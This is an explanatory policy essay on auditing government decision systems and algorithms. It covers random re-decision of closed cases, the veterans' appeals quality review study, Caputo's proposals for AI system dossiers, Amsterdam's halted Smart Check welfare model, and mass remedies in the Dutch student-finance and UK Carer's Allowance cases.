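Appeals can reveal a shared fault when hundreds of claimants complain about the same payroll record. But a fault can go unnoticed for years if the people it harms rarely appeal or can't tell from their letters that anything went wrong. Finding such a fault requires checking decisions that nobody has challenged.

### Deciding closed cases again

The most direct check is to draw closed cases at random and have experienced adjudicators decide them again without seeing the first result. The share they find wrong is an estimate of the whole system's error rate. The number of cases needed is:

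n = z² × p(1−p) / e²

An audit needs a random sample of about z²p(1 − p)/e² cases, where p is the expected error rate, e is the acceptable margin, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. To estimate a 5 percent error rate to within one percentage point, an agency needs 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 cases. At half an hour each, that is about six months' work for one adjudicator. The number of decisions an agency makes has little effect on the sample it needs. An agency that makes a million decisions a year needs 1,822 cases, and one that makes 10,000 needs 1,544.

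The sample must include people who never appealed. In the earlier example, 20 percent of the 10,000 refusals were wrong, but 56 percent of the appealed refusals were. The adjudicators should also contact the claimants, because a file that lists an old cleaning job doesn't show that the job has ended.

A random sample can also point to causes. If software misreads one employer's layoff codes, and that employer's former workers make up 2 percent of all refusals, about 36 of their cases will be in the sample, enough for someone to notice a pattern. A fault that affects one refusal in 1,000 would turn up only once or twice and look like an isolated error.

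US states already do this for unemployment benefits, on a smaller scale. *Workers Denied* (2025), by the workers' rights group NELP, explains how advocates can use the results of the federal Denied Claims Accuracy program to find out why a state wrongly refuses people. A specimen report from the US Department of Labor, for an imaginary "State ZZ", illustrates the limits of small samples. Reviewers checked 131 of the state's 29,674 refusals based on why someone left a job and found one error, a rate of 0.76 percent. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 4 percent, or about 1,200 people.

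The program also misses workers who give up while their claims sit in a fraud queue. States sample only formal, documented denials, according to *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, a federal filing on the program's methods.

An audit should also report different kinds of error separately. USDA, the US agriculture department, samples cases in which states refused, ended or suspended food benefits. In fiscal year 2023 it found a fault in 44.5 percent of them. State rates for 2024 in USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* range from 18 percent in Idaho to 82 percent in Georgia. But the measure counts unclear notices and missed deadlines as well as wrong decisions, so it doesn't show how many households wrongly lost benefits.

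### Quality review of veterans' appeals

The best evidence on whether such checks improve decisions comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals over veterans' benefits. For years, the Board's staff attorneys reviewed a random 5 to 10 percent of judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before it went out. Because the drafts were chosen at random, reviewed decisions should have held up better in court than unreviewed ones if the reviews worked.

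*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared reviewed and unreviewed cases at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, using data on nearly 600,000 cases. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed the Board. According to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, the researchers concluded that the program was unlikely to fix the Board's longstanding problems. A companion paper, *Due process and mass adjudication*, describes years of stop-and-start quality assurance at three federal agencies, which were never clear about its purpose.

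The Board's definition of error probably explains much of the failure. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony from Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes how the reviews worked more recently. Reviewers counted only "undebatable" errors, and both the chief and most of the team had to agree on each one. Even then, the judge could ignore their memo. The Board sampled about 300 cases a month, which is plenty, but a larger sample can't correct for a definition that excludes most mistakes.

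The same reviews produced the 94 percent accuracy rate that the Board reported for 2018, a year in which it decided 62 percent more cases than the year before. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* disputes that rate. Over three later years, according to Curda, the court sent back about 80 percent of the decisions that veterans appealed to it. That figure has the usual limits of a reversal rate, and the court often objected to a poor explanation rather than the outcome. The randomized comparison is more damaging because it doesn't have those limits.

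### Caputo's proposals

Random re-decision measures how a system performed in the past, but software can change overnight. Caputo proposes three additions to US administrative law to deal with this. The first is a dossier on each AI system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. It would cover the whole system, unlike the record of a single decision, and would be more detailed for riskier uses:

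| Part of the dossier | What it would contain for a tool that drafts benefit rulings |
|---|---|
| Role | Whether the tool advises or decides, and how often officials overrule it |
| Data | What it learned from and which records it reads |
| Performance | Error rates, including for different groups and kinds of claim |
| Stress tests | Known failures, and why the agency uses the tool despite them |
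| Monitoring | How much results can shift before someone must investigate |
| Explanations | What anyone can reconstruct about one decision |
| Change log | Every update and the reason for it |
| Responsibility | The official who owns the tool and can approve changes |
| Vendor | Audit rights, access to data and any claims of secrecy |

The dossier would become part of the official record, so a claimant could sue if, for example, the agency never tested for a known failure.

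Under the second proposal, material changes to a model would trigger new obligations. An agency could fix minor bugs freely. But if an update significantly changed the outcomes, the factors that drive them or the groups affected, the agency would have to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its likely effects. If the update in effect changed the legal standard, the agency would have to follow the procedure for amending a rule.

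An agency could run the old and new versions of a model on the same 1,000 closed cases and compare the results case by case. Both versions might refuse 300 claims and still disagree on 80, with the new version approving 40 that the old one refused and refusing 40 that the old one approved. Those 40 new refusals might all involve workers whose employers had cut their shifts to nothing, because the new version treats them as having quit, a rule that an official would have to adopt openly.

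The trigger is legally vulnerable because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that courts can't require public comment when an agency merely changes its interpretation of a rule. Caputo answers that a material change alters the rule itself, but an agency would surely argue that its model only interprets the rule. Congress could settle the question by writing the trigger into law.

Under Caputo's third proposal, "deference to audit", a court would presume that the technical side of an agency's decisions was reasonable if the agency kept its dossier up to date, tested and monitored the system, and had someone independent verify the work. A claimant could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed. Agencies that skipped the audit would face more skeptical judges.

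### Audits for show

An agency might run audits mainly to win in court. A judge who checked only that an audit program existed would have been impressed by the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which had random samples, checklists, full-time reviewers and a published accuracy rate. Caputo would require independent verification to prevent this, with inspectors general and the GAO checking the agencies' own auditors. The GAO did find that the Board had lost data and that nobody could verify its accuracy rate for two of four years, but it reported this about 20 years into the program. Outside audits would have to happen much sooner and more often.

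Judges may also lack the skill to tell a good audit from a bad one. Caputo would have them check that the audit took place and leave its technical content to experts. That seems to ask too little of judges, because some of the most important questions need no technical training. A judge can ask who defined an error, whether the sample included people who never appealed, and what the agency changed after it found errors. For the technical questions, a court can appoint its own expert, as an Austrian court did in the credit-scoring case.

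The presumption could still be hard on claimants, because few can pay an expert to find a specific flaw. It should therefore cover only how well the system works in general, not whether it was right about a particular claimant.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Testing helps only if someone is willing to stop a tool that fails. Amsterdam's caseworkers send suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit homes. From 2019 the city developed a model called Smart Check to select these applications. It gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 facts, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

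The city wanted every group to bear an equal share of needless investigations, so it measured what proportion of each group the model flagged wrongly. It first ran the model on about a year of past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. After finding a bias against migrants, it changed how much weight the training gave to different cases. For example, applications with real problems counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality. The new version did well in tests, and the city tried it on live applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and the Pulitzer Center article give these results:

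| Who selected the applications | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men (by 14%), non-Dutch nationals (by 30%) and people with non-Western nationalities (almost twice as often) |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, so chance may explain part of the reversal. If the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of 800 men and 12.2 percent of 800 women, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. But the model had also failed to help the city find more problems with fewer investigations, which was its main job. It led to more investigations, and each was about as likely to find a problem as before.

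The project's manager wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. The city had spent roughly €500,000 on it by then. This was the right decision on the evidence, but it sent applicants back to caseworkers who had shown a bias of their own, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

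Amsterdam could stop easily because it still had its caseworkers. An agency that has dismissed its adjudicators may feel forced to keep using a faulty tool. Agencies should therefore keep enough staff to take over, decide in advance which test results would suspend the tool, and give someone outside the project the power to suspend it. They can also suspend only part of a tool's work. If software refuses too many people, the agency can let it keep approving claims while staff handle the refusals, and stop collecting any debts the software has calculated.

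### Registers and vendor contracts

A public register lists the algorithms a government uses, so that journalists, lawyers and claimants know what to ask about. Amsterdam entered Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register before the pilot. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, now marks the tool as out of use. As of its last update, in September 2025, it still described the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing applications. It left out the pilot results that undercut both claims, so readers can't tell from it why the city stopped using the tool.

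Registers would be much more useful if agencies had to add test results and the reason for any suspension. When Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for more information, the city gave the reporters the code and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Other agencies could do the same.

When a company supplies the software, the agency can share only what its contract lets it obtain. Caputo recommends contracts that guarantee audit rights, access to data and the ability to switch suppliers. If the company claims trade secrecy, a court could let the claimant's experts see the material under an order not to disclose it.

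Agencies also need the old versions of a model. Suppose an auditor discovers in September that a March update made the software misread layoff codes. If the agency has both versions and a log of which one handled each case, it can rerun the cases and find the people affected. Otherwise it may have to reopen every refusal since March or leave the mistakes in place. Contracts should require the software supplier to keep logs and old versions for as long as people can challenge the decisions, and to give them to the agency if the contract ends.

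### Reopening cases without an application

Robodebt's victims had to bring a class action to get their money back as a group, but the Dutch government has since repaid students without making them apply. Its student finance agency, DUO, gave students who claimed to live away from home a risk score based on their age, type of education and distance from their parents. Tweede Kamer's *Studiefinanciering* (2024), a letter from the education minister to parliament, reports that the scoring labeled students with a non-European migration background high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff then made the bias worse by selecting them for visits six times as often.

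The minister's predecessor halted this selection in June 2023 after press reports, and DUO switched to random checks. Random samples from 2014 and 2017 later showed that age and education predicted abuse too poorly to justify using them. DUO could have learned this years earlier, but according to Computable, the Dutch privacy regulator found that DUO had never evaluated the algorithm.

In October 2024 a court threw out the evidence from one student's home visit because the student had been selected in a discriminatory way. About 80 other cases were pending, and 23 students had asked DUO to reopen closed ones. The minister decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand since 2012, for about 10,000 students, at a cost of more than €47 million. If the government had helped only those who had come forward, about one student in 100 would have benefited. The minister accepted that some students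 who had cheated would also get their money back.

The government then added compensation. Under Tweede Kamer's *Studiefinanciering* (2026), DUO will offer €500 to about 12,000 students who were visited but not penalised, and €2,000 plus interest to the 10,000 who were penalised. Penalised students can ask for an individual assessment instead, but they must then prove their losses and may end up with less. Fixed sums are crude, but they spare most people that burden. About half of the expected €80 million will still go on administration, and the work will last until 2030.

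Britain is reviewing cases one by one to correct errors in Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone. From 2015 to 2025, official guidance on averaging irregular earnings misstated the law. DWP's *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled* announced in April 2026 that the department would review more than 200,000 cases and expected to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers. Officials wrote the faulty guidance, but case-by-case review would also work for faulty software. In October, the department was still telling carers to wait for it to contact them, according to UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026).

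Each remedy suited the error it addressed. The Dutch selection tainted the evidence in every case, so DUO had no reason to review the cases individually. The British guidance probably changed the result for only one carer in eight, so canceling every debt would have erased many correct ones. Caputo draws a similar distinction for courts. Canceling every decision a system has made could overwhelm an agency and leave claimants without a settled outcome, but it may be necessary if the system routinely refused people who qualified.

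Both approaches depend on old records. DUO also tested its selection method on up to 4,000 students between 2009 and 2012, but DUO can't reliably identify those students. They have to come forward themselves, and DUO plans to reach them through a notice on its website.
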